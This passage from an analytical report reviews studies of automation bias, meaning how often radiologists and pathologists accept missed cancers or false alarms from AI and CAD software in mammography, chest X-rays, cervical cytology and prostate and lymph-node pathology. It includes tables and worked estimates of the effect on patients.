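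These four cases show that a wrong label can make radiologists miss cancers they would find alone. The radiologists found nearly all of these cancers unaided, so chance reversals probably don't explain the whole increase in misses. But the sample is too small to give a reliable miss rate for other cancers, because a single X-ray that all five radiologists missed would produce a rate of 25%.

The evidence that the box helped is also weak. The difference between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three reads, although Bernstein and colleagues report it as significant (p = 0.04). The four cancers that the AI called normal had no box, so those X-rays looked the same in both sessions. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort that they could put into the unmarked ones. Practice could explain the improvement equally well, because the session with boxes always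 came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times. Keeping the results on file made no significant difference to how many cancers the radiologists missed (p = 0.13), although it did to unneeded follow-up (p = 0.03).

The researchers chose cases that the radiologists were likely to get right, so that the planted errors would be convincing. They argue that the effect would be larger in practice, where the radiologists would be less sure. That may be true of the switching rate. But real software probably seldom misses a cancer that radiologists find 97% of the time, and radiologists would get fewer of the harder cancers right to begin with, leaving fewer correct answers for the AI to change. In the larynx study, for example, pathologists working without the AI seem to have missed many of the carcinomas that it missed.

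### Mammograms without a mark

An older experiment, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), used the software's own mistakes. The software marked suspicious areas on mammograms, placing about two marks per case, mostly on harmless features. Readers were supposed to examine the films before looking at the marks.

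A British trial with 50 readers had found that the program made no difference to their average performance, but the trial's 180 cases included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong areas in 11, and left 9 unmarked.

Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the program's marks and recalled 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers asked 19 other readers to read them without the program. This control group recalled 68%. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

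| Type of case | With the program | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no mark (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Normal, falsely marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no mark (18) | 94% | 88% |

The gap was largest for cancers without any mark, where readers using the program were correct 25 percentage points less often than readers without it. The net switching rate was 54% for these cancers, compared with 20% for cancers with marks in the wrong areas (both calculated here). A mark in the wrong area may have kept readers looking at the mammogram.

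Six senior readers reviewed the cancers knowing their locations, and their comments led the researchers to classify six cancers as probably undetectable. When these are excluded, 33% of decisions on unmarked cancers were correct with the program and 54% in the control group. This gap is almost as large as the one with all the unmarked cancers included, but it is based on five cancers.

The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the groups because they decided to recruit a control group only after seeing the first results. Readers with the program recalled fewer patients of every kind, including those with correctly marked cancers. If the 9-point gap on those cancers reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks could account for only about 16 of the 25 points (calculated here).

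*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by returning to the original trial, in which every reader saw every case both with and without the program. For cancers the program had not marked correctly, the regression estimated that using it lowered the proportion recalled from 47% to 31% at the worst point on the fitted curve. A simpler comparison of the same cancers found no significant effect. The evidence that missing marks did harm is therefore weaker in the original trial than in the 2004 experiment.

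### Why a missing mark reassures

Alberdi and colleagues propose that readers treated the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. Some may have searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly (an omission error). Others may have seen a suspicious area and decided it was harmless because it had no mark (a commission error). The program was meant to draw attention to areas that readers might overlook, but these readers would have been using it to make a diagnosis.

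In *Automation bias in medical decision making* (2005), the same researchers point out that this is arguably a rational way to handle normal cases. Suppose 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the program marks 90% of the cancers but leaves 30% of normal mammograms unmarked. About 299 of the 1,000 mammograms will have no mark, and on average at most 0.5 of those will show cancer. Seeing no mark therefore lowers the chance of cancer from 1 in 200 to 1 in 600 or less (calculated here with illustrative figures close to those reported for the program), so a reader who relaxes when she sees no marks will nearly always be right.

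This reasoning fails in the cases where the reader most needs help. In the original trial, the program correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 that at least half the readers missed unaided. Suppose she thinks a faint shadow has a 50% chance of being cancer. If a cancer there would be of the easier kind, the absence of a mark could lower that chance to about 15%. If it would be of the harder kind, the chance should fall no lower than 42% (both calculated here). A shadow that leaves an experienced reader in doubt is more likely to be of the harder kind, so she should still recall the patient.

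The readers in the 2004 experiment also had little reason to suspect that the program had become less reliable. They knew it from the trial, where it had missed about a quarter of the cancers, but in the new set it missed two-thirds. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

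In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) later analyzed 2,889 reports on cancer cases from the original trial, looking at individual features on the mammograms instead of whole cases. Readers were less likely to detect a cancerous feature if the program had not marked it, and more likely to call a harmless feature cancer if the program had marked it. In about 13.5% of the recalls, readers had picked out something other than the cancer, so a study that counts only recalls would wrongly count these tumors as found.

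### Eye movements and real AI errors

The most recent of the three experiments used a current commercial program, Lunit, and the mistakes it actually made. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening service, half of them with at least 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. They read all the cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the program's marks.

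The program had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked 14 normal mammograms as suspicious. On the missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it (p = 0.002 according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). The median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the program (calculated here).

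The eye-tracking data give some support to the idea that readers search less with the AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets this as reduced search effort. But the 6% drop (calculated here) seems small beside the number of cancers missed. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumor and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

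Another possibility is that readers became less inclined to recall anyone in the second round. They also recalled fewer of the normal mammograms that the program had wrongly marked. Median specificity on these, the share that readers correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39%. An earlier experiment from 2024, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had a similar result across all its cases, with sensitivity 7% lower and specificity 28% higher with AI support. A general change like this would make readers miss some cancers even if they ignored the individual marks. All of Taib's readers did the unaided round first, so the experiment can't separate such a change from automation bias.

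Averages can hide such losses, as they can in the pathology reader studies. In an experiment described by Hall (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different program. The AI did not change their overall sensitivity or specificity, although they looked longer at the areas with lesions when they used it.

Taib's program missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set because the researchers had chosen cases to include its errors. Suppose a program in routine use missed 10% of cancers (a rate assumed here for illustration) and readers' detection of those cancers fell by 32 percentage points. By this report's calculation, the AI would then cause readers to miss about 3% of all cancers. It could easily help them find more than that among the remaining cancers. In the MASAI trial, which randomized about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women,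 compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people.

Some cancers that readers miss at screening may be diagnosed before the next round, and these are called interval cancers. The completed MASAI trial recorded 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This is reassuring about the AI's overall effect, but readers using it may still have missed some cancers they would have found without it.

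### False negatives compared with false positives

All three experiments measured how readers responded to both kinds of mistake. The table compares the readers' error rates on cases the software got wrong. The mammography figures are 100% minus the published rates of correct decisions, and the row for Alberdi and colleagues uses the cancers without any mark.

| Experiment | Cancers missed, unaided → with software | Normal cases wrongly flagged by readers, unaided → with software |
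|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2.7% → 20.7–33.0% | 51.4% → 80.5–86.0% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | 54% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 29% → 61% | 79% → 61% |

The experiments differed on whether false negatives or false positives misled readers more. In both mammography experiments, missed cancers increased and false alarms decreased, so only the software's false negatives seem to have misled readers. In the chest X-ray experiment, both kinds of error increased, and false positives had the stronger effect. Radiologists lost about 18% to 31% of their correct answers when the label was wrongly "Normal" and 60% to 71% when it was wrongly "Abnormal" (net switching rates calculated for this report).

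The result also depends on whether the measure is the final error rate or the change from readers' performance without the AI. In Taib's experiment, the final error rate was 61% for both kinds of AI mistake. Without the AI, readers had done much better on the missed cancers and somewhat worse on the normal cases, so the equal final rates don't show that readers accepted both kinds of mistake equally.

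Case selection explains part of the disagreement. The four cancers in Bernstein's study were easy to recognize, but the eight normal X-rays were confusing enough that radiologists wanted a CT scan for half of them even without AI. The label "Abnormal" may have been enough to make them act on a doubt they already had. Asking for a scan also had no downside for them in the experiment.

Readers may also have learned which kind of output to trust. The older mammography program marked so many harmless features that a mark was weak evidence of cancer, but an unmarked case was usually normal. Taib's program marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a false mark could come with a score low enough to reassure the reader. On one normal mammogram with scores of 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI, and two did with it. In the chest X-ray experiment,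 by contrast, "Abnormal" was correct on 41 of 49 X-rays and "Normal" on 37 of 41 (calculated here), so radiologists had good reason to take both labels seriously.

Other experiments show that readers can accept false alarms. *The message matters*, a 2024 paper, cites laboratory studies in which readers raised more false alarms when marks were wrong and missed more cancers when marks were missing. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false alarms from the AI made readers more suspicious of normal blood vessels, but it did not test missed aneurysms in the same way.

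If readers do follow whichever output is usually right, pathologists may find false alarms harder to dismiss as the software becomes more accurate. The prostate study by Raciti and colleagues offers some support for this. Pathologists sometimes abandoned a correct "no cancer" reading after a false alarm, but never abandoned a cancer diagnosis after the AI missed the cancer. However, they read many more benign slides than cancerous ones, so they had more chances to make the first mistake, and this comparison excludes deferrals.

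## Evidence from laboratories in routine use

Missed cancers are harder to detect in routine use than in an experiment, where the researchers know which slides contain cancer. In routine use, the pathologist's report is usually the final diagnosis, so if the AI and the pathologist both miss a cancer, the laboratory archives the case as benign and nobody looks at it again. A Dutch trial that used an extra stain to check every case in which neither had found cancer detected a few tiny tumor deposits, but pathologists working without AI missed deposits of that size too. Larger studies have mostly used the pathologist's final report as the correct answer, so they can't count the cancers that both missed.

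### Why accepted misses stay hidden

A false diagnosis of cancer leads to meetings, further tests and perhaps surgery, so someone may notice that there is no tumor. The wrong diagnoses in the electrocardiogram study likewise led to treatment that researchers could trace. Disagreement between the AI and the pathologist can also prompt a second look, for instance when the AI flags a slide that the pathologist considers benign, but nothing prompts one when both read the slide as benign.

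A laboratory can ask a second pathologist to reread a sample of benign cases without knowing the first diagnosis or the AI's result. But she sees the same sections, so she may well miss a cancer that both the software and the first pathologist missed. If she knows that a colleague called every case benign, she will also expect to find nothing, so the sample should include some known cancers.

Laboratories can run AI software on their whole slide archive after pathologists have signed their reports. This can find cancers that pathologists missed when working alone. It is much less useful for finding AI errors that pathologists accepted, because the same program will probably repeat its mistake and another program may have similar weaknesses.

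Some laboratories already use immunohistochemistry on tissue that looks benign. This method colors particular proteins with antibodies, so that a few tumor cells stand out from their surroundings. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, a 2022 article from University Medical Center Utrecht, notes that staining every negative case gives trials of tumor detection a reference standard, which trials of grading lack. But the stain covers only the sections that the laboratory has cut, and staining each section costs money.

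The slowest way to find missed cancers is to wait for them to cause illness or be diagnosed later. Some never are, because they grow slowly or disappear. According to *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening*, a single cervical smear misses 30–70% of all precancerous changes, but some of these regress without treatment. A cancer that appears later may also not have been on the original slide, because a biopsy needle can miss a tumor. Clarke (2025), in *AI tool can detect prostate cancer missed by pathologists*, describes software that looks for subtle signs of cancer in biopsies before the usual changes are visible. A pathologist who called such a biopsy benign had not misread it, despite the headline. Follow-up therefore has to include re-examining the original slide.

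Even a confirmed miss can't be blamed on the AI, since routine records almost never show what the pathologist would have reported alone.

### Cervical screening

Cervical screening has the longest record of people reading slides with automated help. A cytoscreener, a laboratory specialist, searches a slide of cervical cells for abnormal ones, though most slides contain none. The 2011 review *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* distinguishes systems that screen slides without a person from systems that share the work with a screener.

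In the shared design, an imager scans the slide and picks the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. An automated microscope then shows the screener those fields, and she searches the rest of the slide only if she sees something suspicious. One imager could also rank slides by risk and mark the lowest-risk ones as needing "No Further Review".

A case can be missed in several ways. The imager may leave the abnormal cells out of the fields it chooses, so the screener never sees them. It may include them, and the screener may overlook them or think them harmless. Or it may set the whole slide aside. The error can be the screener's only if she was shown the abnormal cells. If they lie elsewhere on the slide, she has followed the procedure correctly and still reported a false negative.

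*MAVARIC*, a British trial (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), measured the combined effect. It randomly assigned about 73,000 women aged 25 to 64 in the Manchester area to manual reading alone or to paired reading, with twice as many in the paired group. In paired reading, the laboratory read each slide both manually and with an imager. The main outcome was detection of CIN2+ (moderate or severe precancerous change, or cancer), confirmed in a tissue sample.

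Automation-assisted reading was less sensitive than manual reading, detecting 92 women with CIN2+ for every 100 that manual reading detected (95% confidence interval 89 to 95). Its specificity was 0.6% higher, which the researchers called inconsequential. LabMedica's *Manual Cytology Preferred to Automatic Method* reports that they advised against using it for primary screening, although it raised productivity by 60–80%.

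The trial could compare the two methods without solving the verification problem. Women whose slides looked normal in both readings usually did not have a biopsy, so lesions that both methods missed remained unknown. Counting these lesions would raise each method's miss rate, but it would not change the ratio between the numbers of lesions the two methods found.

The ratio does not show how much of the loss was due to the imager and how much to the screener. Slides set aside without review probably explain little of it, because Kitchener and colleagues found that setting slides aside in this way, if restricted to routine samples, would have missed under 1% of CIN2+. Most of the loss therefore probably came from the imager's choice of fields or the screener's reading of them. To separate these two causes, a researcher would have to check whether the fields shown for each missed case contained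 abnormal cells. The screeners found automated reading monotonous, which could have made them less attentive, but this does not measure how often they accepted the imager's errors.

Other comparisons of the same generation of equipment have given conflicting results. *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening* reports that an early randomized study found almost twice as many severe lesions and invasive cancers with automation, while a later one found no difference. In an earlier Turkish study, *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020) reread 1,500 archived slides and reported 20% more high-grade abnormalities with an imager than by hand. They counted abnormal readings, whereas the Manchester trial counted disease confirmed in tissue.

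Newer systems use AI to classify the cells. The largest study, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020), covers 0.7 million women. It reports that sensitivity for CIN2+ was higher with AI than with manual reading, the opposite of the Manchester result, and that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI classified as normal. It concludes that the AI could exclude most of these women at the start.

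That agreement is almost no help in estimating how often cytologists accept wrong AI readings. Suppose an AI calls 100,000 slides normal and 300 of them contain abnormal cells. The cytologists would confirm 99.7% of the AI's results if they caught all 300, and 100% if they caught none.

The 2024 study *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* is more informative because it compared AI alone, cytopathologists alone and the two together. Of every 1,000 slides called negative, about 6 were abnormal when the AI worked alone, 11 when the cytopathologists worked alone, and fewer than one when they worked together (converted from the published predictive values). If the groups had similar slides, the cytopathologists must have caught most of the abnormal slides that the AI missed. However, the sensitivity of cytopathologists using AI was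 not statistically significantly different from that of the AI alone.

In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system* (October 2025), one pathologist took an average of 137 seconds to read a slide under the microscope and 44 seconds with the software. The pathologist also reported slightly more abnormalities with the software, including 53 high-grade lesions instead of 48. But more than a third of the 485 cases had originally been reported as containing atypical glandular cells, so the pathologist had good reason to stay alert, which someone who reads hundreds of normal slides in a row may lack.

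Dov and colleagues tried the cervical approach on prostate biopsies, in earlier work that Zhu and colleagues describe. The software selected the 20 most suspicious regions of each biopsy, and pathologists could call the biopsy benign after viewing only those. Sensitivity was 99.2%. As with the cervical imagers, pathologists who viewed only the selected regions would miss a cancer outside them, even if they doubted the software.

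### Lymph nodes with a stain behind every negative

The best check on how often pathologists accept AI misses in tissue comes from CONFIDENT-B, an earlier trial in Utrecht. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which studied sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that breast cancer is likely to reach. Pathologists read 100 specimens with AI and 90 without it, switching every two weeks. The software outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from most to least likely to be cancer. Whenever a pathologist found no metastasis, with or without AI, the laboratory stained the tissue to look for any that had been missed.

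The stain revealed errors that would normally have gone unnoticed. The table shows how many specimens with metastases the software and the pathologists missed before staining. Micrometastases are smaller than 2 millimeters, and isolated tumor cells form clusters of at most 0.2 millimeters.

| Largest deposit | AI alone, AI group | Pathologists with AI | Pathologists without AI, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
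| Isolated tumor cells | 6 of 11 missed | 8 of 11 missed | 7 of 7 missed |
| Micrometastases | 1 of 10 missed | 2 of 10 missed | 7 of 14 missed |
| Larger metastases | 0 of 4 missed | 0 of 4 missed | 1 of 13 missed |

The AI missed tumor cells in seven specimens in its group, and the pathologists missed them in at least four of the same seven, possibly all (calculated here). This high final error rate is poor evidence of automation bias, because six of the seven specimens contained only isolated tumor cells, which pathologists in the control group never found without the stain. The seventh contained a micrometastasis in tissue badly damaged by heat from surgery. Its cells were visible only on the stained sections, so the AI could not have led a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis.

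The AI had partly outlined the pathologist's other missed micrometastasis in yellow and orange. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that the pathologist skipped these marks because yellow ones are rarely cancer. Each slide had about seven yellow marks, and moving between them took time. The harm here came from overlooking a correct warning, much as it came from overruling correct labels in the larynx study.

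Isolated tumor cells usually don't affect treatment, except in patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Three such patients were in the AI group, and in one of them the AI-assisted reading missed the cells but the stain found them. The trial was therefore safe for patients partly because it did not depend on the AI-assisted reading.

The researchers propose to stop staining negative cases except in patients who had treatment before surgery, which would save an estimated €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens. They acknowledge that a small series can't rule out occasional misses. Even if the software had missed none of the 24 micrometastases in the two groups, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 12% (calculated here at 95% confidence). If the laboratory stops staining these cases, it will also lose its means of detecting misses in them.

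The companion trial on prostate biopsies, *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025), included 82 patients and 237 slides, 143 of them with cancer. The laboratory took the same precaution of staining every slide in the AI group on which the pathologist saw no cancer. AI reduced the use of stains per detected cancer by 45% when counted by patient. Pathologists were confident in 80% of their diagnoses with AI, compared with 56% without it.

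The conclusion that AI "maintain[s] diagnostic safety standards" applies to a workflow with this backup. The main results measure stain use, not how many cancers the AI and the pathologist both missed before staining. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence assistance in pathology workflow*, lists Paige, which makes the software, among the funders.

### Prostate biopsies without a separate check

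Two Dutch hospitals tested the same company's software in daily practice between January and June 2025. According to *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), three specialist pathologists read 283 biopsy entries from 130 cases, first without the AI and then with it. In 279 entries, the two readings agreed on whether tumor was present. The other four involved only tumors of the lowest Grade Group, which typically need no active treatment.

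Even if all four changes were from cancer to benign, they would make up only 2% of the 182 entries with tumor (calculated here). The reference standard was the pathologist's own unaided reading, so a cancer that the pathologist missed both times would count as correctly benign, and a change after seeing the AI could be either a correction or a new mistake. The Grade Group changed in 30 of the 182 entries, and those changes could also be either corrections or mistakes.

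The largest of these prostate studies, Articulate Pro, took place in three English hospitals. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them reported with AI. At two hospitals, pathologists first completed 386 cases without AI, including any stains, and locked their reports before opening the AI's results. If the report and the AI's result differed about cancer, the pathologist had to order a stain or ask a colleague. In the next phase, pathologists could see the AI's results from the start and did not have to make these checks.

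In the first of these phases, the AI found nothing suspicious in 11 cases that the pathologists had reported as cancer or as atypical glands too few or too unclear for a firm diagnosis. Two of the 11 were cancers, and the pathologists kept their diagnosis in every case. With so few cases, the result is still compatible with pathologists accepting the AI's reading up to about 24% of the time (calculated here at 95% confidence), and the compulsory check made it harder to defer to the AI.

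The second phase can't provide an acceptance rate, because Browning and colleagues judged the AI against the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing the AI's result. A false negative that the pathologist accepted therefore counted as a correct negative and made the AI look more accurate.

The published counts contain one warning sign. At the two hospitals that completed both phases, pathologists overruled 11 of 54 negative AI results (20%) when they had to commit to a reading before seeing the AI's, but only 2 of 90 (2%) when they could see the AI's from the start (both calculated here). Such a fall would be expected if some pathologists had begun to accept negative AI results.

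This result has other possible explanations. Nearly all the overruled cases were in the atypical category, on which pathologists often disagree. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have been overcautious in the first phase because they knew the AI would check their readings. The share of cases reported as atypical at these hospitals was 5.0% before the AI arrived, 7.3% in the first phase and 3.7% in the second (calculated here). The overall drop from 5.0% to 3.7% could easily be due to chance. Rereading the 88 cases that the AI and the pathologist both called benign in the second phase would help to show which explanation is right.

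One case shows how software can change a pathologist's decision before it gives any result. The pathologist saw a tiny suspicious focus, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing that the AI would check the case afterwards, the pathologist locked a benign report and expected the software to flag the focus if a stain was needed. The software flagged it, and the stain helped reveal a low-grade cancer. If the AI had missed the focus, the pathologist might not have ordered the stain.

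Pathologists also ordered fewer stains once they had the AI. The share of cases with a stain fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. Browning and colleagues attribute this to greater certainty, and many of the omitted stains were probably unnecessary. But a stain is one of the few ways to catch a mistake that the pathologist and the AI share. All eight pathologists who answered the final survey were confident that a case with no flagged areas would be benign in most instances.

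The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) quotes lead author Clare Verrill as saying that the NHS can introduce the software "safely and effectively". The study partly supports this, because the overall pattern of diagnoses did not shift significantly and no pathologist in the locked-report phase dropped a cancer diagnosis because of the AI. However, it did not measure how many cancers the AI and the pathologists both missed. Browning and colleagues themselves warn that over-reliance on the AI could let cancers go undetected, and they advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue.

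### From a rate to a number of patients

An invented example shows what an acceptance rate could mean for patients. Suppose laboratories report biopsies from 10,000 patients, of whom 40% have cancer. The AI misses 2% of the cancers, and pathologists accept 20% of those misses:

missed cancers = 10,000 × 0.40 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 16

Of 4,000 patients with cancer, the AI misses 80. The pathologists find 64 of those and miss the other 16. The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

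| Change to the example | Cancers missed after an AI miss |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| 76% of patients have cancer, as at one English hospital before the AI | 30 |
| AI misses 1% of cancers | 8 |
| AI misses 4% of cancers | 32 |
| Pathologists accept 10% of the misses | 8 |
| Pathologists accept 40% of the misses | 32 |
| AI misses 1%, pathologists accept 40% | 16 |
| AI misses 4%, pathologists accept 40% | 64 |

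Doubling any one input doubles the result if the others stay the same, but in practice a change in one input may change another. A better program still misses the hardest cancers, which pathologists are also more likely to miss, so halving the AI's miss rate could save fewer than half of the 16 patients.

If pathologists working alone would have missed 8 of the same 80 cancers, using the AI would have raised the number missed from 8 to 16.

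Pathologists reading without AI also miss cancers, and probably more than 16. In the Paige reader study, their sensitivity without AI was 88.7%. At that rate they would miss about 450 of 4,000 cancers, but this is probably too high, because the study's slides were unusually difficult and each patient has several slides. In the study by Saraf and colleagues, the majority verdict of 11 unaided pathologists missed 2 of 109 malignant slides, a rate that would mean about 73 missed cancers in 4,000 (both estimates were calculated for this report). A single pathologist would probably miss more than a majority of 11.

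A fair comparison must also include the cancers that the AI flags but the pathologist dismisses. Suppose unaided pathologists miss 3% of 4,000 cancers, or 120. With the AI, they miss the 16 that the AI also misses, plus 1% of the 3,920 it flags, or 39. The total is 55, which is 65 fewer than without the AI. But if the AI missed 5% of cancers and pathologists accepted half of those misses, the total would be 138, and patients would be better off without it.

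A single laboratory would be unlikely to notice the 16. A laboratory that reports on 1,000 patients a year, about as many as one of the English hospitals, would have one or two such cases a year. If it reread a random tenth of its benign cases, and the second pathologist recognized every cancer, it would find one missed cancer about every six years (calculated here).

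## What makes readers more or less likely to accept a wrong reading

Less experienced readers usually follow wrong advice more often than experienced ones, although experience seems to protect better against false alarms than against missed disease. The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Researchers have tried several safeguards on clinicians, but none of the experiments described here shows that a safeguard helps pathologists catch cancers the AI missed.

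### Time pressure

In each round of the tumor cell experiment, participants had a ten-second countdown on half the patches. Rosbach and colleagues counted 19 harmful switches in the 280 assisted reads with the countdown and 19 in the 280 without it. These 38 switches are too few to show that time pressure makes no difference. The countdown could have cut the rate of harmful switches almost in half or nearly doubled it (calculated here at 95% confidence, treating the reads as independent). For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 10%, the researchers would have needed about 1,350 reads in each condition, nearly five times as many as they had (also calculated here).

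The switching rate may also have been higher with the countdown, even though the counts were equal. Working without the AI, participants missed the reference by an average of 15.29 points with the countdown and 13.55 without it. If they also got fewer patches right at the 25% cutoff when hurried, they had fewer right answers that could be switched to wrong ones, and the same 19 switches would be a larger share of the eligible reads.

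After harmful switches, the final estimates missed the reference by an average of 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, because each average comes from only 19 reads with widely varying errors. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.4-point difference runs from about −4 to 21 (calculated here from the published standard deviations).

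The measure of reliance is more informative because it uses nearly all the reads. The modified weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In the regression, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the participant's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Participants therefore probably relied more on the AI when they had less time. This was partly sensible, because time pressure made their own estimates worse but didn't affect the AI's. However, a hurried first estimate predicts the same person's judgment two weeks later less well, so its weight in the regression would fall even if the person's attitude to the AI stayed the same.

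A countdown does not reproduce the pressure of a heavy caseload well. It allows ten seconds for every patch, whereas a pathologist with too many cases chooses where to save time, and the obvious place is on slides that the AI labels benign. The patches were also small enough to take in at a glance. On a whole slide, a pathologist who runs short of time leaves tissue unexamined, which leads to omission errors that the countdown was unlikely to cause. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines in pathology come from the number of specimens. They also cite conflicting results from other fields. In one study, people relied more on automation under time pressure, and in another they relied on it less.

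*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested the effects of interruptions and complexity, using prescribing software without AI. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. In some scenarios, the software missed a dangerous prescription and flagged a safe one instead. The students missed the dangerous prescription in 79% of these scenarios, whether or not the researchers interrupted them with a dose calculation, and in 75% when the patient's history and drug list were longer. Rates this high left little room for a further increase.

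### Experience

Rosbach and colleagues divided participants into four groups by years of experience, from under 5 to over 15. Reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). For people of average confidence, the fitted equation gives a reliance of about 0.65 in the least experienced group and 0.47 in the most experienced (calculated here).

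Suppose a junior and a senior pathologist both first estimate 20% tumor cells, and the AI then estimates 30%. At those rates, the junior's estimate rises to 26.5%, which is past the cutoff, and the senior's rises to 24.7%, just below it. If the AI estimates 40% instead, both pathologists' estimates cross the cutoff.

Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience, so this result depends heavily on a few people. Reliance also includes following good advice, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may underuse an accurate program.

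In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found high error rates among radiologists at every level of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious a breast finding is. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the 10 training mammograms but wrong for 12 of the 40 in the main set. The table shows the share of correct ratings. The last column estimates the net switching rate by assuming that, without any suggestion, each group would have been as accurate on those 12 mammograms as it was on the ones with correct suggestions.

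| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Net switching rate (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |

The estimated switching rates are probably too high, because the correct suggestions likely helped the radiologists. The researchers could not measure the rates directly because they did not compare the results with readings done without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. The ratings are also categories on a scale, so a wrong rating is not necessarily a missed cancer. The difference between the groups is more reliable than the rates, because all the radiologists rated the same mammograms.

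More recent experiments also tested readers without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans, with and without a commercial AI program. In 10 of the 20 cases, the program had flagged something harmless, such as a normal loop in a vessel. The three inexperienced radiologists called these spots certainly normal in 19 of 30 reads without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 for the three very experienced ones.

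Besides changing their ratings from "certainly" to "likely" normal, the inexperienced radiologists recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these findings instead of 9. They also benefited most from the program when it was right. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups had already found nearly every aneurysm unaided. If the inexperienced radiologists had been told to ignore the program, they would have avoided the false alarms but missed more aneurysms.

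In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues found that qualified radiographers did better than student radiographers with both right and wrong AI advice. They asked 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Participants answered first, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. The researchers collected their data in 2021, so they tested older software.

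Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, and qualified radiographers said so in 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% for students and from 68.6% to 64.3% for radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by about 13 points for students and 15 for radiographers.

These changes are rough estimates of the AI's effect. The first answers were about single images and the last about whole examinations, so seeing more views of the same bone may have changed some answers. Many participants also used their phones, which are much worse than a diagnostic monitor for finding a fine fracture.

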